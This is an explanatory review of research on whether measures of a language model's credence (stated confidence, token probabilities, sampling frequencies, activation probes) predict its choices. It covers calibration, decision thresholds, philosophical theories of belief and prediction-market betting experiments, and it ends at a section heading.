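# Do measures of what a language model believes predict what it does?

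## What a belief measure is and what it means for it to predict action

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. People use these models to answer questions, make forecasts and carry out tasks. Researchers often describe them as believing things to some degree, for instance as being 70% confident that a patient has diabetes. Researchers get such a number by asking the model for it or by computing it from the model's outputs or internal state. The number may or may not help predict what the model will do next, and most of the direct evidence on this question dates from late 2025 and 2026.

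Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, illustrate the problem with a hypothetical model that puts the chance of an event at 60%, then turns down a bet on it at 2:1 odds. If the bet wins $2 when the event happens and loses $1 when it doesn't, anyone who believed the 60% and cared only about average winnings would accept, because the expected gain is 0.6 × $2 − 0.4 × $1 = $0.80. The 60% may have been text with no bearing on the later choice. But the model might also be cautious about bets in general, or the 60% might be a poor measure of a degree of belief that some other method would measure better.

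### Four ways of reading a credence

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. People's credences are usually understood as real mental states that, together with their preferences, explain what they do. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) thought it plausible that language models have such states but found the evidence inconclusive. They also doubted that the usual techniques would track these states if they existed. A belief measure is any procedure that assigns a model a credence. Researchers can use one without settling whether the model has beliefs in the full human sense.

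The simplest belief measure is the verbal report, in which researchers ask the model for a probability or a confidence level. A typical prompt, printed in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), contains a question, the model's own answer, and a request for a score from 0 to 100. The report is generated text, which models produce by drawing at random from a distribution, so the same prompt may yield 75 on one occasion and 60 on the next. Keeling and Street object that any single report is only one of several the model could have given.

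Answer-token probability uses the probabilities that a model computes for every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary before it writes anything. If the answer must be "T" or "F", researchers can read the probabilities of those two tokens directly. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) divides the probability of "T" by the sum of the two. With 0.6 on "T", 0.2 on "F" and the rest on other tokens, the measure is 0.75. These probabilities apply to pieces of text rather than to propositions, so "T" may be likely because the statement seems true, or partly because the wording of the prompt favours it.

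A researcher can also ask a model the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer. In Keeling and Street's example, a model that names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials gets a credence of about 0.95, and one that names him in only 40 gets about 0.4. Pal and colleagues draw 100 answers and have another model judge how many agree with the answer the tested model gives with the randomness removed. These frequencies depend on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before each draw. If two possible answers have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 at temperature 1, the model gives the favoured answer 90% of the time at temperature 0.5 and about 63% at temperature 2. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1, with no truncation of unlikely tokens, because that matches the distribution the model learned in training.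 They add that nobody has explained why even those frequencies should track a credence.

The remaining measure is a probe, a small classifier that reads a piece of information from the model's activations, the arrays of numbers that the network computes between input and output. Researchers might record activations while the model processes statements they know to be true or false, then fit the probe to separate the two. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in a form that a classifier can extract. It doesn't show whether the model uses that information, which Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion requires for something to count as a belief. The researchers also supply the labels, so some of what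 the probe appears to find may be knowledge that came from them.

### When two measures disagree

These procedures frequently give different numbers for the same question, so they are not interchangeable measures of one quantity. In *Confidence Under the Hood*, Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 multiple-choice questions and compared its answer-token probabilities with its stated certainty. Asked where "you" met your best friend since kindergarten, GPT-4 chose "school" with a probability of 0.99, then chose a certainty label that the researchers scored as 0.20. Asked where someone would worry about finding a cavity, it gave "teeth" a probability of 0.69 but a stated certainty of 1.00.

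The kindergarten question suggests one way such gaps arise. "School" is clearly the best option, but nobody could know from the question where a particular person met a particular friend. The token probability may reflect that "school" is the best option, while the verbal report may reflect that the actual meeting place is unknown. If so, the two numbers concern different propositions and need not agree.

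Across whole sets of questions, Kumar and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.42 for GPT-4, where 1 means the two measures put the questions in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) found correlations between 0.13 and 0.38 for four models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation. When they sorted the questions into ten groups and compared averages, most of the correlations rose steeply, in one case to 0.95. So the measures often shared a broad trend, but neither predicted the other well on a single question, which is what matters for forecasting a single decision.

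Those models are old. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) is more recent but still covers only small models, five from the Qwen2.5 family with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their verbal reports of confidence had a correlation of 0.086 with the readings of a probe trained to predict whether repeated answers would disagree. Even two forms of verbal report, a score from 0 to 100 and a choice among five verbal labels, had a correlation of only 0.126 with each other.

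Token probabilities have a similar weakness. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. Across five open models and four sets of questions, the average token probability of the answer was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the text reversed which was better calibrated, verbal reports or token probabilities.

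*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) warns against settling such disputes by treating the internal number as the real belief and the verbal report as a distorted copy, because token-based confidence is itself a proxy, as is any estimate from repeated samples. Comparing proxies with one another cannot show which of them, if any, predicts what the model does. That requires looking at the model's choices and knowing what choice a given credence would imply.

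### From a credence to a choice

Decision theory links belief to action through expected utility. An action's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and the best action is the one with the highest expected utility. For a yes-or-no decision, this rule reduces to a single probability cut-off.

Consider whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, one of the decisions that Smolin and Wilder put to their models. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing, that testing a healthy patient (a false positive) costs 1 unit, and that failing to test a sick one (a false negative) costs 2. Let p be the credence that the patient has the disease. Testing then has an expected cost of 1 − p, and not testing has an expected cost of 2p. Testing is the better choice when

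1 − p < 2p, that is, when p > 1/3.

This cut-off is the decision threshold, the credence at which the decision-maker should switch from one action to the other. It equals the loss from a false positive divided by the sum of the losses from a false positive and a false negative. If a false negative is r times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is 1/(r + 1), so ratios of 4, 9 and 19 give thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%. A bet that wins r dollars or loses one has the same threshold. At 2:1 odds it is about 33%, so refusing the bet at a credence of 60% looks odd. For someone maximising average winnings, refusing at that credence would make sense only if the bet paid less than about 67 cents for each dollar at risk.

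Ghosh and colleagues tested a decision of this type. Their models could answer a question or pass, with 1 point for a correct answer, minus 2 for a wrong one and nothing for a pass. Answering has a higher expected score than passing when the credence in the answer exceeds two thirds. Asked separately for a numerical confidence score, the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses. They passed in 26.8% of those cases, even though confidence that high, taken at face value, favors answering. These are small models, though, and the same pattern would appear whether they failed to work out what the scoring rule implied or their stated confidence had no connection to their choices.

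The threshold depends on the stakes the decision-maker actually weighs, which may differ from those in the prompt. A model that accepts bets only when its credence is above 70% would refuse the bet in the opening case. Its credence would still govern its choices, and an observer who had seen a few of them could predict later ones well.

### Predictive and incremental validity

Predictive validity is how well a measure forecasts a later outcome that it is supposed to bear on. For a belief measure, the outcome is an action (a choice, bet, abstention or tool call) that the model takes in a separate query or at a later step. The separation matters because if the model writes "60%" and then chooses within the same conversation, the number is part of the input to the choice, and the two may agree for that reason alone. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*,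 note that asking people for their beliefs can likewise influence what they do afterwards. With a language model, researchers can avoid this by opening a fresh context for the decision.

A common score for such forecasts is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the model acted has a higher measured credence than a randomly chosen case in which it did not. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The concordance index applies the same pairwise comparison to outcomes with more than two values, such as ratings on a scale.

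AUROC depends only on the order of the cases, so the cautious bettor with its threshold of 70% can score a perfect 1, just like a model that switches at one third. This is convenient when the model's preferences are unknown, but it also means that a model can have a high AUROC even if it ignores the stakes in its instructions.

A belief measure can also score well without adding any information. For example, a patient's age and blood results may already predict well whether a model will order a kidney test, and a credence that only reflects those facts would not improve the prediction. Incremental validity is the predictive power that a measure adds to the task description and other simple predictors. To estimate it, researchers fit one predictor of the action on the task description alone and another on the task description plus the credence, then compare the two on new cases.

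Ghosh and colleagues' results show how much the choice of baseline can change the verdict on a probe, although their probes predicted whether repeated answers would disagree rather than a downstream action. On questions about well-known facts, a probe in an early layer of the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model reached an AUROC of 0.796, but a classifier given only the words of the question reached 0.838. On grade-school arithmetic, a probe on the base version of the same model did provide information beyond the question's wording, scoring 0.708 while the word-based classifier was at chance (0.495).

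A model's credence may affect its action even if measuring that credence adds no incremental validity. If the model computes its credence from the patient's age and blood results, a good enough predictor that uses the same data will capture whatever the credence contributes. The lack of incremental validity shows only that an observer who already has that predictor gains no predictive accuracy by measuring the belief.

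### Why calibration is a different property

Most research on model confidence has studied accuracy, which is whether the answers are right, and calibration, which is whether the stated probabilities match the frequencies. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the claims to which it assigns a probability of 80%. Both properties relate the model to the world, whereas predictive validity relates a measurement of the model to what the model does. A model can be accurate and calibrated even if its measured beliefs don't predict its actions at all, and the reverse is also possible.

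Whether a model's probabilities are accurate is a separate question from whether they predict its actions. For example, 40 of 100 patients in one group have kidney disease, as do 90 of 100 in another, and patients should be tested if their probability of disease is above one third. One model assigns 20% to everyone in the lower-risk group and 60% to everyone in the higher-risk group. It is badly calibrated and wrongly leaves the lower-risk patients untested, but it always acts on its credences, so anyone who knows them can predict every decision. A second model reports the true rates, 40% and 90%, but orders tests only for patients whose files arrive in the morning. If arrival times are unrelated to risk, its reported probabilities don't help predict which patients it tests. Yamin and colleagues draw the same distinction between a decision-maker who is miscalibrated in good faith and a model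 whose reports do not reflect what governs its decisions.

We therefore cannot infer from a calibration score how well a belief measure predicts action. Pal and colleagues compared seven models and found that the rank correlation between calibration and how closely the models bet in line with their measured beliefs ranged from −0.46 to 0.25, depending on the belief measure and the payoff rule. With only seven models, correlations of that size cannot be distinguished from zero.

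A measure may be well calibrated and still be of little use for prediction. A forecaster who gives the average frequency of rain as the forecast every morning is well calibrated but never distinguishes a wet day from a dry one. Ghosh and colleagues found something close to this on 842 questions for which they had all the measures. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.037 for verbal reports and 0.070 for agreement among repeated answers, yet agreement was about twice as good at separating questions the model got right from those it got wrong. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments, reports that other small instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time under a simple prompt, whether or not they are right. Probes on the same questions separate right from wrong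 answers with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8. Because the stated confidence is almost always near its maximum, it gives an observer very little basis for predicting when such a model will act and when it will hold back.

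## Why action counts as a test of belief

Philosophers judged beliefs by their effects on action long before language models existed. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, wrote in his essay *Truth and Probability* (1926) that the degree of a belief is a causal property of it, roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". He wanted to put numbers on beliefs. *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief* emphasises that he thought it unhelpful to say what degree of belief is rational before saying what a belief of that degree is.

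Ramsey assumed that people act in the way they think most likely to get them what they want. He admitted that this psychology couldn't account for all the facts but defended it as a useful approximation. In *Probability and Partial Belief* (1929), he dropped the psychological reading and treated degrees of belief as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility. A credence can therefore be either a state that produces choices or a number that summarises a pattern in them. Researchers who assign credences to language models may mean either.

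### Four standards for a belief representation

Herrmann and Levinstein set out four standards that a representation inside a model should meet to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Such a representation could be a pattern of activations that a probe can decode. It can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

A representation is accurate if what researchers decode from it is mostly true on questions where they expect the model to know the answer. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model succeeds at its tasks, which a representation that was usually wrong about easy questions couldn't do. But researchers can check accuracy only on settled questions, where most true sentences are also easy to verify online or accepted by scientists. A probe may have learned to detect any of these properties. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes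 on statements without negations, and the probes seemed to separate true statements from false ones. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had trained on some other negated sentences.

Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to fit together. A model with a high credence in a statement should have a low credence in its negation and about the same credence in a paraphrase, and the measure should also work for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". Researchers can check this without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the credences in "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. But many things other than belief are coherent. The sentences true in a merely possible world are consistent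 with one another, and so are those true in a carefully plotted novel. Herrmann and Levinstein found that a probing method Collin Burns and colleagues built around coherence was fragile, which they attribute to the many other structures that satisfy the same constraints.

Uniformity means that one decoding method works across subjects, so that a probe fitted to statements about cities can also read beliefs about patients. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this standard for a practical reason: without it, researchers would struggle to read beliefs on subjects where they didn't already know the answers. They also report weak evidence against uniformity from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that the direction in a model's activations that separates true from false sometimes differed between affirmative and negated statements about cities.

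Information could meet all three of these standards without the network using it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore add a fourth standard, use, which requires that the model tend to use the representation, in a role appropriate for belief, to determine what it outputs. A representation of truth that affected only the length of a model's answers would not meet this standard, because it would influence the output without playing that role.

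Suppose a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone who is going out in the rain and wants to stay dry. Researchers alter the model's activations so that its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" moves from true towards false. If the model then recommends the newspaper instead of the umbrella, that is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief.

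The umbrella example works because the prompt states the goal. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that they can't predict much about what a system will do with a belief without knowing its goals. A model that aims to tell the truth and a model that aims to deceive would both do better with more true beliefs, but they would behave quite differently. Their general test is therefore loose. A model that moves from false beliefs to true ones should usually get better at its task, whatever the task is.

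### Forecasting, causing and believing

Suppose a probe's readings let researchers predict which patients a model will send for a kidney test. The researchers could claim that the readings predict the model's actions, that the measured state causes those actions, or that the state is a belief. The predictive claim requires only a stable association between reading and choice. The causal claim requires evidence that changing only that state would change the choice. To call the state a belief, researchers would also need to show that it responds to evidence, fits with the model's other beliefs, and guides different actions when the goal is different.

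A state can cause an action without being enough to predict it. Suppose 100 copies of a model all represent a statement as true, and half are told to be honest and half to lie. Every copy's answer depends on the representation, and reversing it would reverse the answer. But an observer who knows only the representation can predict no better than chance whether a given copy will affirm the statement.

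A state can also cause and predict actions without being a belief. Keeling and Street point out that a probe that reads the strength of a model's desires could separate true statements from false ones better than chance if those desires happened to correlate with truth. Desires drive action too, so the probe's readings might predict choices well. To find out whether the probe was reading beliefs or desires, researchers would need cases in which the likely outcome and the desirable one differ.

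The claim that a belief causes an action is harder to interpret for a language model than for a person. Researchers measure the belief and observe the action in separate conversations, and a standard model keeps no memory between them, so no single state persists from the measurement to the action. If a credence of 60% causes the choice, the model must have formed that credence again from the same case description. The causal claim is therefore about a kind of state that the model forms whenever it considers the case.

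### The argument, premise by premise

The reasoning behind action tests runs as follows:

1. A model's beliefs and desires jointly produce its actions.
2. The measure tracks the relevant belief.
3. Researchers know the relevant desires.
4. Therefore the measure, taken together with those desires, should predict the action.

"Desires" here can simply mean whatever the model's choices favour. In an experiment, researchers usually try to set them by writing a payoff rule into the prompt.

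The argument also assumes that the model works out which action is best given its belief and the payoffs, and that its belief is the same when it acts as when researchers measured it. The second assumption can't be taken for granted. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write several separate passages of reasoning about the same case and asked for probabilities after each one. Roughly half the variation in the probabilities for a given case depended on which passage the model had written. A probability measured in one run may therefore differ from the one that guides a choice in another.

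A failed prediction can have several explanations. Suppose missing a case of kidney disease counts twice as much as ordering a needless test, so a model should order the test when its credence in the disease is above one third. The model reports a credence of 45% but doesn't order the test. The report may have been wrong, and the credence behind the choice may have been 25%. The model may instead have ignored the payoff rule and weighed the two errors equally, which would raise its threshold to one half. It may have had the right credence and weights but failed to combine them. Or it may not have used a credence to choose. The choice alone gives no reason to prefer one of these explanations to another.

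Correct predictions can mislead in the same way. Suppose researchers measure a credence of 60%, assume that the model weighs missed cases and needless tests equally, and correctly predict that it will order the test. The model's actual credence might be 30%, and it might weigh missed cases four times as heavily as needless tests, so that it orders the test whenever its credence is above 20%. The prediction would then be correct only because the researchers' mistakes about the credence and the weights cancelled out.

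Keeling and Street describe a theorem of the statistician Leonard Savage. If an agent's preferences among possible acts meet certain consistency conditions, there is exactly one set of credences and one set of utilities on which the agent maximises expected utility, apart from the choice of zero and unit for the utilities. An observer who saw enough consistent choices could therefore infer the agent's beliefs and desires together. Formal tests for models with unknown preferences also look for patterns across many choices. However, if researchers infer a credence from a set of choices, testing it against those same choices would be circular. They have to test whether it predicts new choices.

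Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that language models provide the evidence this approach requires, mainly because of its premise about desires. If a person would rather get a dollar if P is true than if Q is true, we can infer that they think P is more likely, because people generally want dollars. A model can't receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. They conclude that bets and payments for accurate forecasts are ineffective ways to find out what a model believes.

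This objection seems too strong for a model that reliably follows payoff rules, since an instruction to maximise points can take the place of a wish for money. The bet then tests belief and compliance together, and a bad bet may be a failure of either. Herrmann and Levinstein's other objection, that models show too little behaviour to interpret, has also weakened since 2024. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes systems that work in coding environments and draft and send e-mails, which gives observers more behaviour to interpret.

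### What a successful prediction would establish

Even perfect predictions would not settle whether researchers had found beliefs, because philosophers disagree about what beliefs are. According to interpretationism, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. This definition comes from Goldstein and Lederman (2025), as quoted by Smolin and Wilder. Interpretationists build on earlier philosophers such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) cites Dennett's view that anything whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

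Under interpretationism, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain it in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, attributing beliefs to a system must give a simpler explanation of its behaviour and accurately predict what it would have done in other circumstances. Success on one set of prompts would fall well short of this. But a belief doesn't need any particular internal counterpart, because the overall pattern of behaviour is what matters on this view.

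For an interpretationist, it is close to true by definition that beliefs and desires produce action. If a proposed set of beliefs made no sense of what a model did, the model wouldn't have those beliefs. What the model says is part of the behaviour to be explained, so refusing a bet doesn't automatically count for more than stating a probability of 60%. The interpreter looks for the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of both, and may decide that the model believed what it said and was cautious about betting.

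Representationalists hold that a belief is a state inside the system. As Friedman and Duede describe the view, this state must carry information, have content that can be true or false, be able to cause things to happen and play a certain role in how the system works. Accurately predicting a system's actions is then evidence of belief but not proof, since a system might act as if it believed something without containing any such state. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) examine internal representations and dispositions to act separately. They argue that language models meet key conditions of several theories of representation. According to Friedman and Duede, however, Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence on how models use these representations unclear.

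Keeling and Street raise a different doubt. They think that scientists who attribute credences to a model mean real mental states that help cause its behaviour. If scientists meant only a summary of the model's choices, they would cite consistent choices as evidence, but they mostly cite the model's stated confidence and how often it gives each answer. Keeling and Street then question whether such mental states are the best explanation of what models can do. A model that finds its way around a simulated space by typing "move left" and "move right" may have degrees of confidence about the layout, or it may instead have learned statistical patterns in language that are good enough for the task.

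Keeling and Street are no more confident in the belief measures. A model trained to mimic human language might talk about its confidence whether or not it had any. Answer-token probabilities are also hard to interpret, because a model that gives 70% to "Yes" may also give 12% to "probably", and Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the two into one credence. These problems are reasons to doubt the argument's second premise, that the measure tracks belief, and their doubts about whether models have credences threaten the first.

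A measure could still predict actions well. Smolin and Wilder present their tests as purely predictive and note that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. But predictive success should make such a sceptic less confident. If one number accounted for a model's bets, abstentions and tool calls in unfamiliar settings, credences would explain its behaviour much better than they explain spatial reasoning alone.

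### An actor, a market follower and a shared prompt

An actor plays a man who believes his wine is poisoned. On stage he says so, refuses the glass and warns the other guests. Anyone who knows the character's beliefs can predict all this, but the actor does not believe the wine is poisoned and may drink it in the interval. A measure of the character's credence would predict what the actor does during the play but not what he does offstage.

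The philosopher Michael Bratman uses "acceptance" for a related attitude, which is treating a proposition as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. Friedman and Duede argue that a representation of something merely accepted could meet the same criteria as a belief, including use, and that current probes are too coarse to tell the two apart. They would instead look at behaviour across contexts, because beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one context to another, whereas acceptance varies with the practical stakes. An actor who treats the wine as poisoned on stage will drink it after the show if offered a large sum, but someone who believed it was poisoned would probably refuse.

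Language models can also play roles. Smolin and Wilder distinguish between the beliefs of the underlying model, the model in a particular conversation, and the model in a particular persona. If researchers want to know only what a model will do in a role, the persona's credence may be the right thing to measure. The comparison with the actor is limited, because his life off stage reveals what he believes. If a model stayed in character in every possible setting, an interpretationist would have no grounds for denying that it held the character's beliefs, though a representationalist could still look for a different belief inside the model.

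A trading agent could copy its probabilities from a prediction market. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens costs 62 cents there, the agent states a probability of 62%. When it is offered the same contract elsewhere for 55 cents, it buys, for an expected profit of 7 cents at that probability. Its stated probability predicts its purchases, and changing the prediction market price it reads would change what it buys.

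This agent could have beliefs even though it copies its credences from a market, since people often borrow credences too. Someone who hears a forecast of a 70% chance of rain and packs an umbrella believes that rain is likely. The copying matters more when the market gives poor guidance or none. If decisive news breaks while the market is closed, a person who understood the news would revise their credence, but the agent would keep stating 62%. If a second market prices the event not happening at 45 cents, the agent's credences add up to 107%. On events that nobody trades, it has no credence at all. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, it could be accurate and could use its credence to make choices, but it would do badly on coherence and uniformity. Measuring its credence would also have no incremental validity for an observer who could see the market price.

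The trading agent's number at least causes its purchases. But a measure can predict actions even when the measured state has no influence on them, if both depend on the same words in the prompt. Suppose that 50 of 100 patient files contain the word "urgent". A model reports an 80% probability of disease for each urgent file and 20% for each of the others. It orders tests for 45 of the urgent patients and 5 of the rest. Counting ties as half, its reports predict its orders with an AUROC of 0.90. The model may nevertheless order the tests only because "urgent" often preceded a test order in its training text, and not because of the probability of disease.

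Some dependence on the prompt is unavoidable, because the prompt contains the model's evidence about the patient. Checking for incremental validity would not help either, because the reports would predict nothing beyond what the word "urgent" already predicts, whether or not the model's credence led to the order. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to change the credence while keeping the word in place, for instance by adding a blood result that makes disease very unlikely. If the reported probability falls to 5% and the model orders just as many tests, the reported credence was probably not causing its decisions. If the model orders fewer tests, the credence becomes a more plausible cause, although the blood result might have affected the orders directly.

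Researchers can avoid that last ambiguity by leaving the prompt alone and altering the model's internal representation. Herrmann and Levinstein cite an experiment of this kind as possible evidence that a model uses such a representation. Marks and Tegmark altered the activations that seemed to represent a statement such as "Paris is in France" as true, then checked how the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False" changed. But a true-or-false answer is still a report of belief. Even if the altered state controls that answer, it may not affect what the model bets or which tool it calls.

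## Bets that agree or disagree with stated probabilities

### From a credence to a stake

The probability a model gives an event and the market price together determine which side of a bet the model should take. How much it should stake also depends on how it values money. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.60. On a prediction market, a Yes contract, which pays $1 if the event happens, costs 40 cents, and a No contract, which pays $1 if it doesn't, costs 60 cents. Each dollar spent on Yes buys 2.5 contracts, so the model wins $1.50 if the event happens and loses $1 if it doesn't. At a probability of 0.60, the expected gain is 0.6 × $1.50 − 0.4 × $1 = $0.50 per dollar.

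If the model has linear utility, meaning it values every extra dollar equally, it should stake all $100 on Yes. Its expected gain is $50, although it has a 40% chance of losing everything. It should make the same bet at any credence above 0.40, and stake everything on No at any credence below 0.40. The decision threshold is therefore the market price, which varies between questions.

Under logarithmic utility, doubling one's money is always worth the same amount and losing all of it is infinitely bad. A bettor who stakes a fraction f of the capital on Yes then wants to maximise

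0.6 × log(1 + 1.5f) + 0.4 × log(1 − f).

The maximum is at f = 1/3, a stake of about $33. For any credence p above the price q, the best fraction is (p − q)/(1 − q), which here is (0.60 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40). If p is below q, the bettor should stake (q − p)/q on No. Gamblers call this rule the Kelly criterion. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) includes it among several rules for turning language models' forecasts into bets. These rules calculate the bets from the forecasts, so the profits measure how good the forecasts are. Researchers have to let the model choose the bet to find out whether it acts on its forecasts.

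A model might reasonably treat the market price as evidence and move its credence towards it. If it moves halfway, from 0.60 to 0.50, its stake falls from $33 to about $17 under logarithmic utility and doesn't change under linear utility. Under either, the bet stays on Yes as long as the credence is above the price. Partial deference to the market therefore can't explain why a model that reported 0.60 would bet on No.

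A model can treat the market price as separate evidence instead of averaging it with its own credence, and this can sometimes reverse its bet. Suppose a model starts at 50%, its own evidence takes it to 55%, and a market with independent evidence stands at 60%. Together, the evidence supports about 65%, so the model should buy Yes at 60 cents even though it reported 55%. This reversal can only happen when the reported credence lies between the starting point and the price.

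### Seven models and 366 forecasting questions

The main experiment of this kind is in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025), a later version of *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*. The researchers tested three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small) and four closed ones (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) on 366 questions from Metaculus, a website that collects probability forecasts from its users. Each question had at least 100 forecasters and opened after January 1, 2025, which the researchers give as the latest training cutoff among the models. One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027.

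The researchers measured each model's credence by verbal report and by answer-token probability. They then showed the model the Metaculus probability as a market price and told it to maximise either linear or logarithmic utility. The prompt instructed the model to form its own estimate, compare it with the price and bet accordingly, with no option to abstain.

Pal and colleagues first checked whether the models could calculate the optimal bet by having them bet on a fair coin, with the market probability of heads set at either 25% or 75%. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet optimally under both utility functions. GPT-4o mini and Mistral did so under linear utility but were $8 to $21 off under logarithmic utility. Llama always chose the right side but was $33 to $50 off. Gemma chose the wrong side in two of the four cases, once staking everything on it. It may not have understood the task, so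 its later bets are weak evidence of whether it acts on its beliefs.

On the Metaculus questions, the researchers measured how far each bet was from the optimal bet given the model's measured credence. This distance is zero for the optimal bet and $200 when a model stakes $100 on one side and should have staked $100 on the other. They compared the models with two baselines, one that never bet and one that bet as if every event had a 50% chance. Under logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from optimal than those of both baselines, whichever belief measure the researchers used.

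The no-betting baseline is hard to beat under logarithmic utility. If a model's credence is 0.50 and the price is 0.454, the optimal stake is only about $8. A model that bets $20 on the correct side misses the optimal stake by about $12, while not betting would miss it by only about $8, but the models weren't allowed to abstain. A large average distance from the optimal stake can therefore result from betting too much on the correct side.

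The results on the direction of bets avoid this problem. Pal and colleagues counted how often a model bet on the side that its measured credence favoured at the given price. Across seven models, two belief measures and two utility functions, no combination exceeded 79%. Choosing at random would give about 50% for two-sided bets. The GPT models bet on the opposite side more often than on the favoured one.

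A model can make a directional mismatch by betting on the outcome it considers more likely. At a credence of 0.70 and a price of 0.80, the right bet is No, so betting Yes is a mismatch even though the model thinks the event will probably happen. Mismatches also differ greatly in cost. With a credence of 0.60 and a price of 0.40, a model that stakes $100 on No has an expected loss of $33, whereas staking it on Yes would have an expected gain of $50. With a credence of 0.41 at the same price, choosing No over Yes lowers the expected return by only about $4. Both count as one mismatch, and under linear utility both are $200 from the optimal bet. When a credence is this close to the price, a small fluctuation in it is enough to change the favoured side.

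Random variation in the bets can't explain most of the mismatches. Pal and colleagues found that each model chose the same side under linear and logarithmic utility around 90% of the time. If each bet had about a 5% chance of landing on the wrong side by accident, two bets would disagree about 10% of the time. A belief measure that captured whatever determined the bets would then match them about 95% of the time. So the models were choosing sides on some fairly stable basis that the measured credences captured poorly.

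### Why a bet can miss the measured credence

That stable basis could be a different credence, because the models gave their original probabilities without seeing a price, and a price can change a forecast. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) tested models on markets about which keywords companies would mention in earnings calls. The forecasts were better calibrated when the models treated the market probability as a baseline to evaluate. Although Pal and colleagues told their models to make an estimate before comparing it with the market, the price was already in the prompt. A bet that contradicts the original probability might therefore agree with the estimate the model made after seeing the price. Comparing each bet with both estimates would show whether the mismatch came from a change in the model's estimate or from how the model acted on it.

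A model that deferred completely to the market, adopting the price as its credence, would expect no gain from either side and, because it had to bet, would choose arbitrarily. But the instructions gave the model little reason to defer. They said that payouts were in line with the market probabilities, which might suggest a fair market, but also that the market was inefficient and might not reflect the true odds. Arbitrary choices also wouldn't agree around 90% of the time unless the model habitually chose one side.

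The instructions might have encouraged this habit. The Metaculus prompt that Pal and colleagues print has only one worked example, in which the trader's estimate is ten percentage points above the market's and the right bet is $18.30 on Yes. A model that imitated the example would favour Yes regardless of its credence. One version of the coin-toss prompt also wrongly recommends staking $13.30 on No at a credence of 0.15 and a price of 0.25, when the Kelly formula gives $40. That error could affect how much a model stakes but shouldn't affect which side it chooses.

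Answer-token probabilities also may not have been credences at all. The researchers measured them by making the model answer "T" or "F" immediately, whereas it could reason before betting. Averaged over their experiments, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.428 for answer-token probabilities and 0.127 for verbal reports. But the verbal reports, which the model gave after some analysis, also matched the bets at most 79% of the time, so replacing token probabilities with stated ones would not remove the problem.

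Herrmann and Levinstein's doubt about using money to test a model's beliefs applies here too. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, argue that it is hard to make an incentive credible in simulation and hard to justify assuming any particular utility function for a model, and they prefer tests that assume none. By contrast, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), a pilot study with fictional stakes, argues that the size of a stake signals confidence more clearly than hedged prose does. The coin-toss results suggest that lack of motivation isn't the main problem for the stronger models, since GPT-4o followed both payoff rules exactly. But a coin's probability is obvious, and a model that applies a rule correctly to a coin might fail to apply it to a credence it has to form itself.

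The main limitation of this result is the age of the models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 are well behind current systems, and Smolin and Wilder found that refusals of apparently favourable bets and similar mismatches were substantially less common in the most capable models they tested. The 79% ceiling applies to only seven models and isn't a reliable estimate for a model released in late 2026.

### Looking up answers and standing by them

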